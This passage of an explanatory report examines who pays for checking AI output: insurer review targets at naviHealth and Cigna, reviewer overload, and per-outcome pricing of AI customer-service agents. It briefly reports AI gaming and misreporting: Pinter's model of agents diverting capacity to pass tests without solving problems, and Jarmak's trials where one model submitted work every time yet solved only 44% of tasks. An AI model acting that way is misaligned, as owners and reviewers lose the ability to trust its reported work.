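Customers who would suffer the damage have a reason to pay for checking, even if the law doesn't make the firm liable. Suppose customers bear all the damage in the ten-dollar example. A reviewed report is worth 6.40 dollars more to them than an unreviewed one and costs the firm 3 dollars more to produce. If the firm charges 14 dollars for it instead of 10, the firm earns 10 dollars instead of 9, and the customer is 2.40 dollars better off.

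But the customer has to be able to tell that the review took place. Otherwise the firm could charge 14 dollars, skip the review and keep 13. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay extra for credible proof, such as tamper-evident records of who approved a piece of work. But such a record can't show that anyone read the report. If buyers can't tell good checking from bad, they won't pay more for good checking, and firms that check properly may lose business to cheaper ones that don't.

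The risk of losing repeat business can give a firm a reason to check its reports even where proof is lacking. Skipping a review saves the firm 3 dollars and adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance that a faulty report goes out. Skipping is therefore a bad deal if each faulty report would cost the firm more than 3/0.016 = 187.50 dollars in lost profit. At a profit of 6 dollars a report, the firm loses about that much when a customer who would have bought about 32 more reports leaves.

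This protection weakens in the same way as a reviewer's incentive does. If customers notice only one faulty report in four, it works only if they would otherwise buy about 125 more reports. That number doubles if the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1%.

Examples from law and medicine suggest that high enough stakes can keep people checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-drafted briefs because court sanctions, malpractice claims and a damaged reputation would be worse for them than the work of checking. It also says that doctors still review AI-written records because patients' safety depends on them. The paper cites courts that punished lawyers for invented citations, but these cases don't show how many other lawyers now check every reference.

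Firms may also gain directly from checking. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses spent 26% of their AI time reworking what it produced, and that those that spent the longest on rework tended to report more hours saved. This could mean that careful firms get more out of AI, but firms that use AI heavily would have more to rework and more hours to save anyway.

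Another objection is that market prices may already restrain the misuse of AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to something their owners didn't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As agents divert more capacity, they do less of the useful work, so firms want fewer employees to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. The agents then have less incentive to divert more, because their objective in the model gives some weight to profit.

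In Pinter's model, more verification doesn't always make people better off. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their reason to divert capacity. But people can gain if all firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification, so firms may still spend too little on verification relative to AI. The model assumes that the agents give real weight to their owner's profit, and Pinter obtained plausible values for its parameters by asking AI models.

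Reputation and repeat business best encourage a firm to check its work when the person harmed by a mistake is also the customer. The jobseekers whose payments stopped under Australia's compliance framework had not hired Deloitte and could not take their business elsewhere. Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim, or whose alibi is missing from a police summary, is in much the same position. Unless they or someone acting for them can make the organisation pay for the mistake, it can check less and keep the money it saves.

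## What happened where human reviewers were held to output targets?

Former reviewers at two large American health insurers say that meeting their output targets left them little room for the judgment they were hired to use. Both companies deny that targets or software decided anyone's claim, and no court has yet settled the question. People who review AI-written code and reports describe a similar strain, but it seems to come more from the amount of work than from a target.

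### A 1% margin for recovery

Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home to recover from a stroke or a broken hip, her insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, gives much of this work to naviHealth, which it bought in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long each patient will stay by comparing her with similar people in a database of 6 million.

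Case managers, who are licensed clinicians such as nurses and therapists, follow the patient's progress. They can approve more care but can't refuse it, according to UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A case manager who can't tell whether Medicare covers further care refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who must judge it individually against Medicare's criteria. A federal judge ruled in 1987 that nursing-home patients have a right to such an individual assessment.

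In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, found both targets in internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their 2023 series. A naviHealth spokesperson did not deny the 1% target, but said it drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients.

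According to the documents, the target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm allotted a total of 100 days to ten patients, a 1% margin let them stay 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a forecast of 17 days. If all 27 had the same forecast, they would have 459 days in total, and the 1% margin for the whole list would be less than five days. A trade group for nursing homes described a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Those extra days alone would have used up the 1% margin in this example three times over, and the 3% margin as well.

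Other patients would then have had to leave early to make up the difference. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those that ended because the patient went back to hospital, so a patient who relapsed in her first week improved her case manager's figures.

Chance also affects whether a case manager meets the target. If the forecasts are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, chance alone would push the total for 27 patients over the 1% margin about 46% of the time. Over a year, with some 580 patients, the figure would still be about 30%. A case manager can't reliably meet such a target by doing her job well, but she can improve her odds by pressing for discharges. Judging only the company-wide figure would largely remove this problem, but STAT also saw a presentation that tracked case managers against the target month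 by month.

### What the case managers did

Former case managers told STAT that supervisors wanted patients out by the forecast date and demanded explanations when they stayed longer. They said naviHealth's doctors refused most requests for extensions, and that case managers could lose their jobs for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job in 2023. She said the reasons included her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

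Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. But Lynch herself thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support a longer stay for him.

Patients could appeal to an outside contractor. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Supervisors also tracked appeals for each case manager, Lynch said, and asked her why she had so many. In Kerr's example of an insurance company, staff learned to pay too much because the company counted complaints. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target encouraged the opposite, and case managers understood that they should talk patients out of appealing. NaviHealth said it asked about appeals to improve its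 service and did not try to interfere with anyone's rights.

Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was recovering from brain surgery in July 2022, when the 3% target applied. His wife won two appeals against naviHealth's decisions to stop paying for his care but lost the third. He came home with a fever, and the next morning he did not know who he was. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis and died the following March. His case shows how much these decisions can matter to a patient, but not whether the target influenced this one. naviHealth declined to discuss the case without a privacy waiver.

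Dolores Millam's case shows the role of the forecast more clearly. She broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict forecast that she would need 15 days of care. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying soon afterwards, when she still needed a hoist to leave her bed. She stayed for nearly three months and ran up a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full. But UnitedHealthcare stopped paying before the 3% target existed, so the target can't explain that decision.

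### What UnitedHealth disputes

UnitedHealth Group maintains in a filing that only doctors refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It accepts that case managers use the tool's forecast to help decide when to review a patient, but says they make the final choice of date. The forecast therefore has some influence even if no doctor sees it, because an earlier review gives the company an earlier chance to stop paying.

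The doctors' contribution is also in dispute. The filing lists about 122 medical directors and 2,000 case managers, or one doctor for every 16 case managers. In 2021, when staff complained about a doctor who kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote. NaviHealth told STAT that it trains its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

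The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found a steep rise in refusals at an earlier stage. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care in nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and similar facilities in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. A length-of-stay target doesn't directly explain this rise, since most of these patients hadn't yet begun a stay. Internal rules may explain more of it. Until November 2023, naviHealth's frontline staff had to send whole categories of request to a doctor, including most requests from people who already lived in a nursing home. Two current or former employees told STAT that the doctors usually refused these requests. NaviHealth said that the cases were complex and that it didn't know its refusal rates.

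UnitedHealthcare said the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of this kind of care, according to *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company again about the refusals in July 2026.

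Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth soon after STAT's report on the 1% target. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to wrongly end or refuse their coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. The court will therefore examine the company's process, specifically whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. It won't decide whether any patient should have stayed longer.

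In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against damages based on premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Magistrate Judge Elkins expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

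### 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check doctors' bills for about 50 cheap tests and treatments. The software compared the codes for the procedure and the patient's diagnosis. If the combination was on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, Cigna paid the claim automatically. If not, one of its medical directors had to sign the refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators said they expect that doctor to examine the patient's records.

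Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the company's PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 from internal documents. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening a file. Each month the company sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

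A little arithmetic suggests that the speed was part of the design. Suppose a full-time doctor works 340 hours in two months.

| Time spent on each refusal | Hours for 300,000 refusals | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 59 |

Cigna allotted four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. At that pace, reviewing the PxDx refusals would have occupied most of the little over 70 doctors on its monthly list. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

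Muney also explained that Cigna wanted the system because an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which made it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a proper review cost $200, each refusal would have lost the company $65. With almost no review, nearly the whole $135 was a saving. The margin calculation is the same as for the ten-dollar report, except that here the cheap review made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna had previously paid.

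According to an estimate in one internal document, only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid a dispute, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence of how many refusals were right.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors usually document a deficiency with that same test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

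### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The system did match codes by fixed rules and didn't learn from data, but rules for sorting claims are an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The case is still relevant to AI because the doctors' job was to approve a machine's answer, and they could have reviewed a learning model's answer in the same way.

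The company also pointed out that patients had already received their treatment before PxDx checked the bill, and that most owed nothing extra after a refusal. Cigna added that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It said its medical directors had no incentive to refuse claims, and that the savings went to its clients, mainly employers. Muney was certain that PxDx had improved Cigna's own profits too.

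Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* relates Cigna's most important claim, that a physician individually reviewed each mismatch and received no more than 50 at a time. This is hard to reconcile with an average review time of 1.2 seconds. A doctor could perhaps confirm in that time that two codes didn't match, but the software had already detected the mismatch.

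In March 2025, Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, dismissed parts of a class action over PxDx and let the rest continue (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He found that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because Cigna had shown that the system hadn't refused their claims. But he rejected Cigna's argument that a medical director makes the decision if she merely "pushes the button" (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025). Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, both sides asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

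### A doctor who took too long

Cigna's doctors also handled ordinary cases, in which a nurse examined a request before a medical director made the final decision. These cases are a better test of what a target does, because the doctors had a file to read and could choose how long to spend on it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes what happened to Debby Day, who had worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years.

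Every month, Cigna gave its medical directors a dashboard with a score for each of them. The company wouldn't explain the score, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced it for 87% of the doctors:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked.

If a doctor worked 160 hours in a month and had only cases allotted four minutes each, she would have to decide 2,400 of them to score 100%. At eight minutes per case, she would decide 1,200 and score 50%. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to reach 70% or risk dismissal, which would mean averaging 5.7 minutes per case for a doctor with only four-minute cases.

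The formula does not measure whether the decision was right. Day found that one nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound scan of a patient's neck as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip. In another file, Cigna had refused a test because it assumed the patient had a sexually transmitted disease, when the problem was toenail fungus. Correcting such mistakes took time, which lowered her score, as the multitask model would predict. She and others asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but she says nobody would tell them.

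Day said that colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on. Cigna replied that it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp refusals, and that anyone in a hurry would find it quicker to approve everything. The objection is reasonable, since a speed target alone encourages whichever answer takes less time. But another former medical director said that refusing was faster because the nurses had already written the justification. If so, the target made mistakes more likely, and the nurses' drafts meant that those mistakes were wrongful refusals. AI drafts could have the same effect.

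Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also acknowledged that managers might use the score to discuss a doctor's work if it differed greatly from that of her peers. Day took a long leave and retired in 2022.

### More drafts than reviewers can read

In software, a colleague usually reads a programmer's changes before they take effect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) writes about large organisations and assumes they were short of reviewers even before AI began writing code. Suppose a team's reviewers can properly check 40 changes a week and its programmers write 35. If AI doubles that to 70, then even without an output target the reviewers must either let 30 changes a week pile up or spend 43% less time on each.

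A manager who sets an output target might choose the number of changes submitted, which is a poor guide to whether the software works. Jarmak reports 1,750 trial runs covering 50 tasks and four AI models. One model submitted work in every trial, so it would have scored 100% on a count of submissions, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its trials.

These were trials, not a company's ordinary work, so they don't show how many of the failures a human reviewer would have let through. They do suggest that a team could produce more code without lowering its quality if automatic tests rejected work that fails and reviewers spent their time on the rest. But as Jarmak also points out, code can pass tests that don't cover the behaviour that matters.

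In New Zealand, an industry panel told Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington about the same problem with reports and presentations. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), they say that a document's writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. With AI, the writer does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%.

Those percentages can change even if each report takes no more work to review. If a report once took eight hours to write and two to review, the split was 80 to 20. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the review still takes two hours, the split becomes 20 to 80. The overload comes from the number of reports. In the eight hours it used to take to write one report, the writer can now produce 16, which need 32 hours of review. Tate and Yang add that the drafts can also need more repair, because people now generate reports on subjects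 they don't know.

Tate and Yang write that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go". The organisations they spoke to reported burnout and high turnover. A senior manager at a multinational told them about wanting to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the smaller team delivered as much as before, each engineer would be responsible for four times as much work. The article is a comment piece and gives no figures for errors or hours, so it is better evidence of how the work feels than of what reviewers miss.

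### Telling a bad target from a heavy workload

One way to separate the two is to ask whether more time would have helped. The case manager with 27 patients sometimes had 40, and said it was impossible to process all of their cases properly. A shorter list would have let her read more of each file. But with ten patients at 17 days each, the 1% margin would have been 1.7 days in total, so one slow recovery would have been even more likely to make her miss the target. Day took the extra time, and her employer threatened to dismiss her for it. In PxDx, by contrast, more time would have helped little unless Cigna had also shown its doctors the patients' records.

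Lack of skill explains little of what happened in the insurance cases. Day caught the nurses' mistakes. In 2021 naviHealth's staff marked patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics as not ready to leave, and the company's doctors stopped payment anyway. These people knew enough to object but lacked the authority to prevail. Skill could become a problem later if experienced reviewers leave. Tate and Yang expect junior replacements to trust AI more and approve its work faster.

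It is harder to say whether nH Predict is a bad model, because naviHealth has published no study of its accuracy. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of past stays also reflects who could afford to remain, so a forecast built on them may repeat old inequalities. Several former employees found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it after UnitedHealth bought the company. If they are right, the same forecasts did more harm as targets than as guidance. But naviHealth also hired many more clinicians and standardised their training at about that time, and the employees who spoke to STAT may not have been typical.

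Refusals can also rise without a forecast or a numerical target. Humana, another insurer, held training sessions on assessing requests for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of aftercare. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Humana's refusal rate for these requests grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, but it couldn't establish how far Humana used predictive software.

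Faster review isn't necessarily worse, either. When UnitedHealthcare tested an automated model for such requests in early 2021, decisions became quicker and refusals rose. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The decisions could therefore have become more accurate, but no one can confirm that from speed and refusal figures without knowing how the refused patients fared.

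Better evidence about targets may come from the Minnesota lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for case managers and medical directors going back to November 2017. The records should cover the years before the 3% target, the year it applied and the move to 1%, so the plaintiffs may be able to see whether the same people cut stays shorter each time the margin narrowed.

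## Does paying AI vendors per outcome make them answerable for results?

Outcome-based pricing makes AI vendors only partly answerable for results. A vendor charges its customer only when an agreed result is recorded, so it earns nothing when its AI visibly fails. But the vendor usually chooses the measure that stands in for that result. Under the published prices, a harmful answer costs the vendor at most its fee, typically a dollar or two.

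Paying per outcome has gone furthest in customer service. Companies used to pay for customer service software per employee who used it, which makes little sense when an AI system answers customers itself. Some vendors began to charge for each conversation instead, whether or not it helped the customer. HubSpot charged 1 dollar for each conversation its AI agent handled until April 2026, when it switched to 50 cents for each conversation the agent resolves. At the 65% resolution rate HubSpot reports, a thousand conversations now cost 325 dollars instead of 1,000. If the rate fell to 50%, HubSpot would earn 250 dollars, while under the old price it would still have earned 1,000.

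### What counts as resolved

Vendors define a resolution quite differently. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules under which Intercom sells its AI agent, Fin, and HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* gives that company's rules. Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explained his company's rules to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Zendesk introduced its current rules in May 2026, and the Zendesk prices come from analyst Craig Durr in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*.

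| Vendor | Price per resolution | When silence counts as a resolution | What prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | She asks for more help or a person, or later returns to the same conversation |
| Zendesk | $1.50 with a volume commitment, otherwise $2.00 | After 72 hours, if an AI model reads the conversation and judges the request resolved | The conversation fails the AI check or goes to a human |
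| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours after her last message, if the AI cited a source or carried out an action | She asks for a person, or uses a phrase that triggers a transfer, within the 72 hours |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | After two hours by message or ten minutes by phone, if there were at least two turns | Her last feedback is negative, or she goes to a human without leaving positive feedback |

Fin sets the period of silence at 24 hours when it runs inside another company's help desk software. In September, Salesforce completed its purchase of Intercom, by then renamed Fin, so one of the four vendors now owns another (Salesforce, 2026).

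All four count at least some silent customers as satisfied. Sher says that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human. A request for a human normally cancels the charge. But a firm can have Fin collect details before the transfer, and if the customer gives up at that stage, Intercom still charges for a resolution.

When Salesforce launched its scheme, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Its formal rule is narrower, because the business using the service still pays 2 dollars when an unhappy customer leaves without saying so. Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje answered that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab. Raje is right, but this means Salesforce can't keep its launch promise.

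Zendesk has the strictest rule on silent conversations. If one fails the AI check, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution" and charges nothing. Under an earlier rule, the AI only had to confirm that the bot's reply was relevant, which is a much easier test to pass. In a press release, Zendesk (2026) described the new check as independent confirmation. The model that checks is separate from the one that answered, but Zendesk supplies both and does the billing.

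### The returned kettle under four contracts

Suppose the online shop had let an AI agent answer the woman who returned her kettle. The agent cites the shop's refund policy, and she writes "thanks" and waits for her refund, which isn't coming because of the warehouse's mistake.

Under Intercom's rules, the customer's thanks confirm a resolution. HubSpot's conditions are met after 72 hours and Salesforce's after two hours. Zendesk's AI check would probably pass the conversation too, since the text contains a clear question, an accurate statement of policy and a grateful customer. The error is in the warehouse log, which the check doesn't cover. The shop would pay between 50 cents and 2 dollars even though the answer didn't solve the customer's problem.

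Intercom's and HubSpot's contracts differ more when a customer complains two weeks later. Intercom cancels its charge if she returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. HubSpot makes the conversation's status final after 72 hours, so her complaint doesn't change it. If she replies to the old email, HubSpot reopens the conversation, and the shop pays again if the AI repeats its answer and she gives up.

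Suppose an employee of the shop notices the warehouse's mistake and writes to the woman before she complains. HubSpot still charges for the AI's answer, because the customer didn't ask for a transfer to a human. Intercom also charges when a colleague joins after Fin has answered. The shop pays for both the AI's answer and the employee who corrected it. Under these two contracts, the vendor loses nothing when the shop's reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

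### The price of a solved problem

Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations in a month and Intercom bills 600 of them as resolved. The bill is 600 × 0.99 = 594 dollars. If 150 of those 600 customers gave up, the AI solved only 450 problems, and each one cost

594 / 450 = 1.32 dollars.

The shop's employees handle the other 400 conversations. Suppose the vendor then changes the AI so that it offers a human less readily, and 50 of those 400 customers leave without saying anything instead. The vendor bills for 650 conversations and earns 49.50 dollars more. If an employee's time costs 6 dollars a conversation, the shop saves 300 dollars and is 250.50 dollars better off after the extra charge. The resolution rate rises from 60% to 65%, even though 50 more people have an unsolved problem.

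A vendor would be unwise to do this on purpose, since the shop may eventually lose those customers and blame the software. But a vendor that tests several versions of its AI and keeps the one with the highest resolution rate could get the same result by accident. As at Kerr's insurance company, the measure could reward the wrong thing, in this case an AI system that is hard to complain to.

### From resolutions to outcomes

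A different flaw in Intercom's original metric was that the company was paid only when no human took part. For a disputed transaction, a firm might want Fin to gather the facts and an employee to make the decision, but Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that the company earned nothing for such work. A vendor paid this way does better when its customers leave people out of the work.

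On 12 March 2026, Intercom began to charge for "outcomes" from its AI agent, Fin, which include some handoffs to employees. A firm pays 99 cents when Fin completes a procedure that the firm wrote to end with a handoff. It pays nothing if Fin hands over because it couldn't help or because the customer asked for a person. Whether the firm pays depends partly on where it writes its instructions. It is charged when Fin follows guidance attached to one procedure, but not when Fin follows a rule for the firm's whole account, even though the customer may have the same experience.

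Charging for completed handoffs removes Intercom's reason to avoid human decisions. But a handoff is an output, because the customer's problem is still unsolved when Intercom earns the fee. Intercom also defines an outcome as Fin, its AI agent, successfully completing whatever action the firm using it configured, which can include actions that don't help anyone.

Sales leads are even further from a result. Intercom charges a firm 9.99 dollars when Fin finds that a prospective buyer meets the firm's criteria and directs her to a sales call, a trial or a sign-up page, and 99 cents when it turns her away. If Fin accepts 20 of 100 prospects and four of them buy, the bill is 279 dollars, or about 70 dollars per sale. If looser criteria let in 40 prospects and the same four buy, the bill is 459 dollars, or about 115 dollars per sale. The firm writes the criteria itself, though, so it can tighten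 them.

Other vendors still don't charge for work that the AI shares with an employee. Durr gives the example of an AI system that identifies the customer, finds her order and cuts an employee's work from 15 minutes to two. Zendesk calls this an "assisted escalation" and doesn't charge for it. This saves the buyer money, but it gives Zendesk the incentive that Intercom has just removed.

### Who checks the count

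In each of these schemes, the vendor defines the outcome and its software applies the definition. Buyers can inspect the results to some extent. Intercom lets a firm look up every conversation it paid for, and Zendesk keeps the records for up to two years. In a dispute, Raje said, Salesforce can supply full transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly. Such an audit would show that the woman with the kettle sent no negative feedback, but not whether she got her money.

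The shop can find that out from its own payment records. Suppose it traces a random 100 of the 600 billed conversations and finds that 25 of those customers still had their problem. The true share is then probably between 17% and 33%, so each solved problem costs between about 1.19 and 1.48 dollars, a range narrow enough to negotiate with. For questions that leave no trace in its records, the shop would have to ask the customers, and few reply, as The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out.

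Even a perfect count would leave out the harm wrong answers do. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong and does 50 dollars of damage, and the vendor could catch every wrong answer with an extra check costing 5 cents per answer. The check would prevent an average of 50 cents of damage per answer. But the vendor loses its 99-cent fee only if the customer objects. If half of the affected customers do, the check saves the vendor only about half a cent per answer, so the vendor has no financial reason to add it. The vendor would have to bear roughly a tenth of the damage for the check to pay for itself.

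Some vendors do more than waive the charge when their product fails to deliver an outcome. According to the software company Sequence, Intercom has advertised a 90-day money-back guarantee and a performance programme with a payout of 1 million dollars. These promises cover the overall performance of Fin, its AI agent, while compensation for a particular customer's loss depends on liability terms, warranties and insurance.

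### How much of the price should depend on the outcome

Customer service conversations are short and numerous, but a consulting project is a larger piece of work. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) examines how much of the fee for such work should depend on results and how much on inputs such as hours worked. The client sees two imperfect signs of the consultant's effort, the outcome and the reported cost, and can pay a fixed fee plus a rate for each.

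In their model, effort depends only on the sum of the two rates. The client can therefore divide a given sum between the outcome and the inputs in whatever way exposes the consultant to the least risk, since it has to compensate the consultant for risk. The best division is

weight on outcome / weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal / noise in the outcome signal.

Noise here means variance, the average squared distance from the true value. The formula extends Holmstrom's informativeness principle to two signals and gives the noisier one less weight.

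The noise in the outcome has two sources. Measurement noise comes from recording the result inaccurately. Attribution noise comes from everything else that affected it, such as the state of the market or the client's other projects. Suppose the cost signal has noise of 4, and the outcome has measurement noise of 6 and attribution noise of 2. The ratio is

4 / (6 + 2) = 0.5,

so outcomes should carry a third of the performance-related pay and inputs two thirds. If software then measured the outcome perfectly, the ratio would rise to 4 / 2 = 2, and outcomes would carry two thirds. Better measurement can't raise it any further, because the attribution noise of 2 remains.

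The model also gives the total amount of performance-related pay. For each extra dollar of value that the consultant's effort creates, the best sum of the two rates is

1 / (1 + r × k × N), where N = (outcome noise × cost noise) / (outcome noise + cost noise).

The consultant's dislike of risk is r, and k measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. If r × k is 1, the best total rises from 27 to 43 cents on the dollar when measurement improves.

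AI can also shift pay towards outcomes simply by making hours less informative. When consultants use it privately, their hours no longer show how much work they did. If that raises the cost noise from 4 to 12 and leaves the outcome noise at 8, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but total performance pay falls from 27 cents to 17, and the contract should rely more on a fixed fee. A consulting firm that advertises a larger share of outcome-based fees may therefore have weaker incentives than before.

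Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that hybrid contracts, which combine a fixed fee with payments for usage or results, are the lasting arrangement wherever it is unclear how much the vendor contributed to a result. They contrast a fraud-detection system, whose accuracy the client can measure and credit to the vendor, with strategic advice, whose effects are hard to separate from those of everything else the client does. Only experiments reduce this uncertainty, such as withholding the service from a random group and comparing the results.

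They discussed the subject informally with three senior executives at Accenture, one of the consulting firms whose practices their paper analyses, and Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford has received a gift from the firm. They say the gift was for general support, that Accenture had no right to review the paper, and that they used nothing from the discussions as evidence. The formula follows from standard contract theory, so these connections matter more for the choice of examples than for the formula.

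Their example of Agentforce, Salesforce's range of AI agents, is weak. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* largely offers a choice between schemes, rather than the three-part hybrid of subscription, usage and outcome charges they describe. A firm can't combine payment per action with payment per conversation in one account, and the agent that Salesforce sells by the resolution has no usage charge. Fin comes closer to a hybrid, with a base fee of 49 dollars a month that includes 50 resolutions, but at 600 resolutions that fee is only about 8% of the bill.

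The model may also understate the problems with charging per resolution. It assumes that noise matters because the seller dislikes risk, which suits a firm with one large project. A vendor that handles millions of conversations bears little risk, because random errors in the count largely cancel out. But errors that always favour the vendor, such as counting silence as success, accumulate. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos warn that people who know how they are measured may work on the measure instead of the job, but their formula doesn't include this.

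In customer service, too, it can be hard to tell which results the AI caused. Of the 450 customers whose problems went away in the earlier example, perhaps 100 had asked about a parcel that was due the next day anyway. If so, the AI made a difference to 350 people, at $1.70 each.

### Is it better than the alternatives?

Despite these faults, paying per resolution gives a vendor more reason to help than paying per employee or per conversation. In the example, the vendor earns nothing from the 400 conversations that employees had to finish. A firm that tries an AI agent and finds it useless also loses little money. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* says that paying for verified resolutions aligns what vendors charge with what businesses want. This is most plausible for password resets and similar tasks, where both sides can easily agree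 that the job is done.

Fin's average resolution rate rose from 67% in March 2026 to 76% in September, by the company's own figures. A strong incentive to improve would be expected to produce a rise like this, but AI models also got better generally over those months. Because the count includes customers who gave up, it is also unclear how much of the increase was real.

Evidence on how many companies pay per outcome is limited. In May 2025 an analyst quoted by Salesforce (2025) said most businesses still preferred to buy licences. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports a survey of 830 software buyers in the first half of 2026. Of these, 18.7% used outcome-based pricing and 17.1% paid a monthly price per user, a difference that could easily be chance. Futurum also works for technology vendors, and the survey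 covered business software in general.

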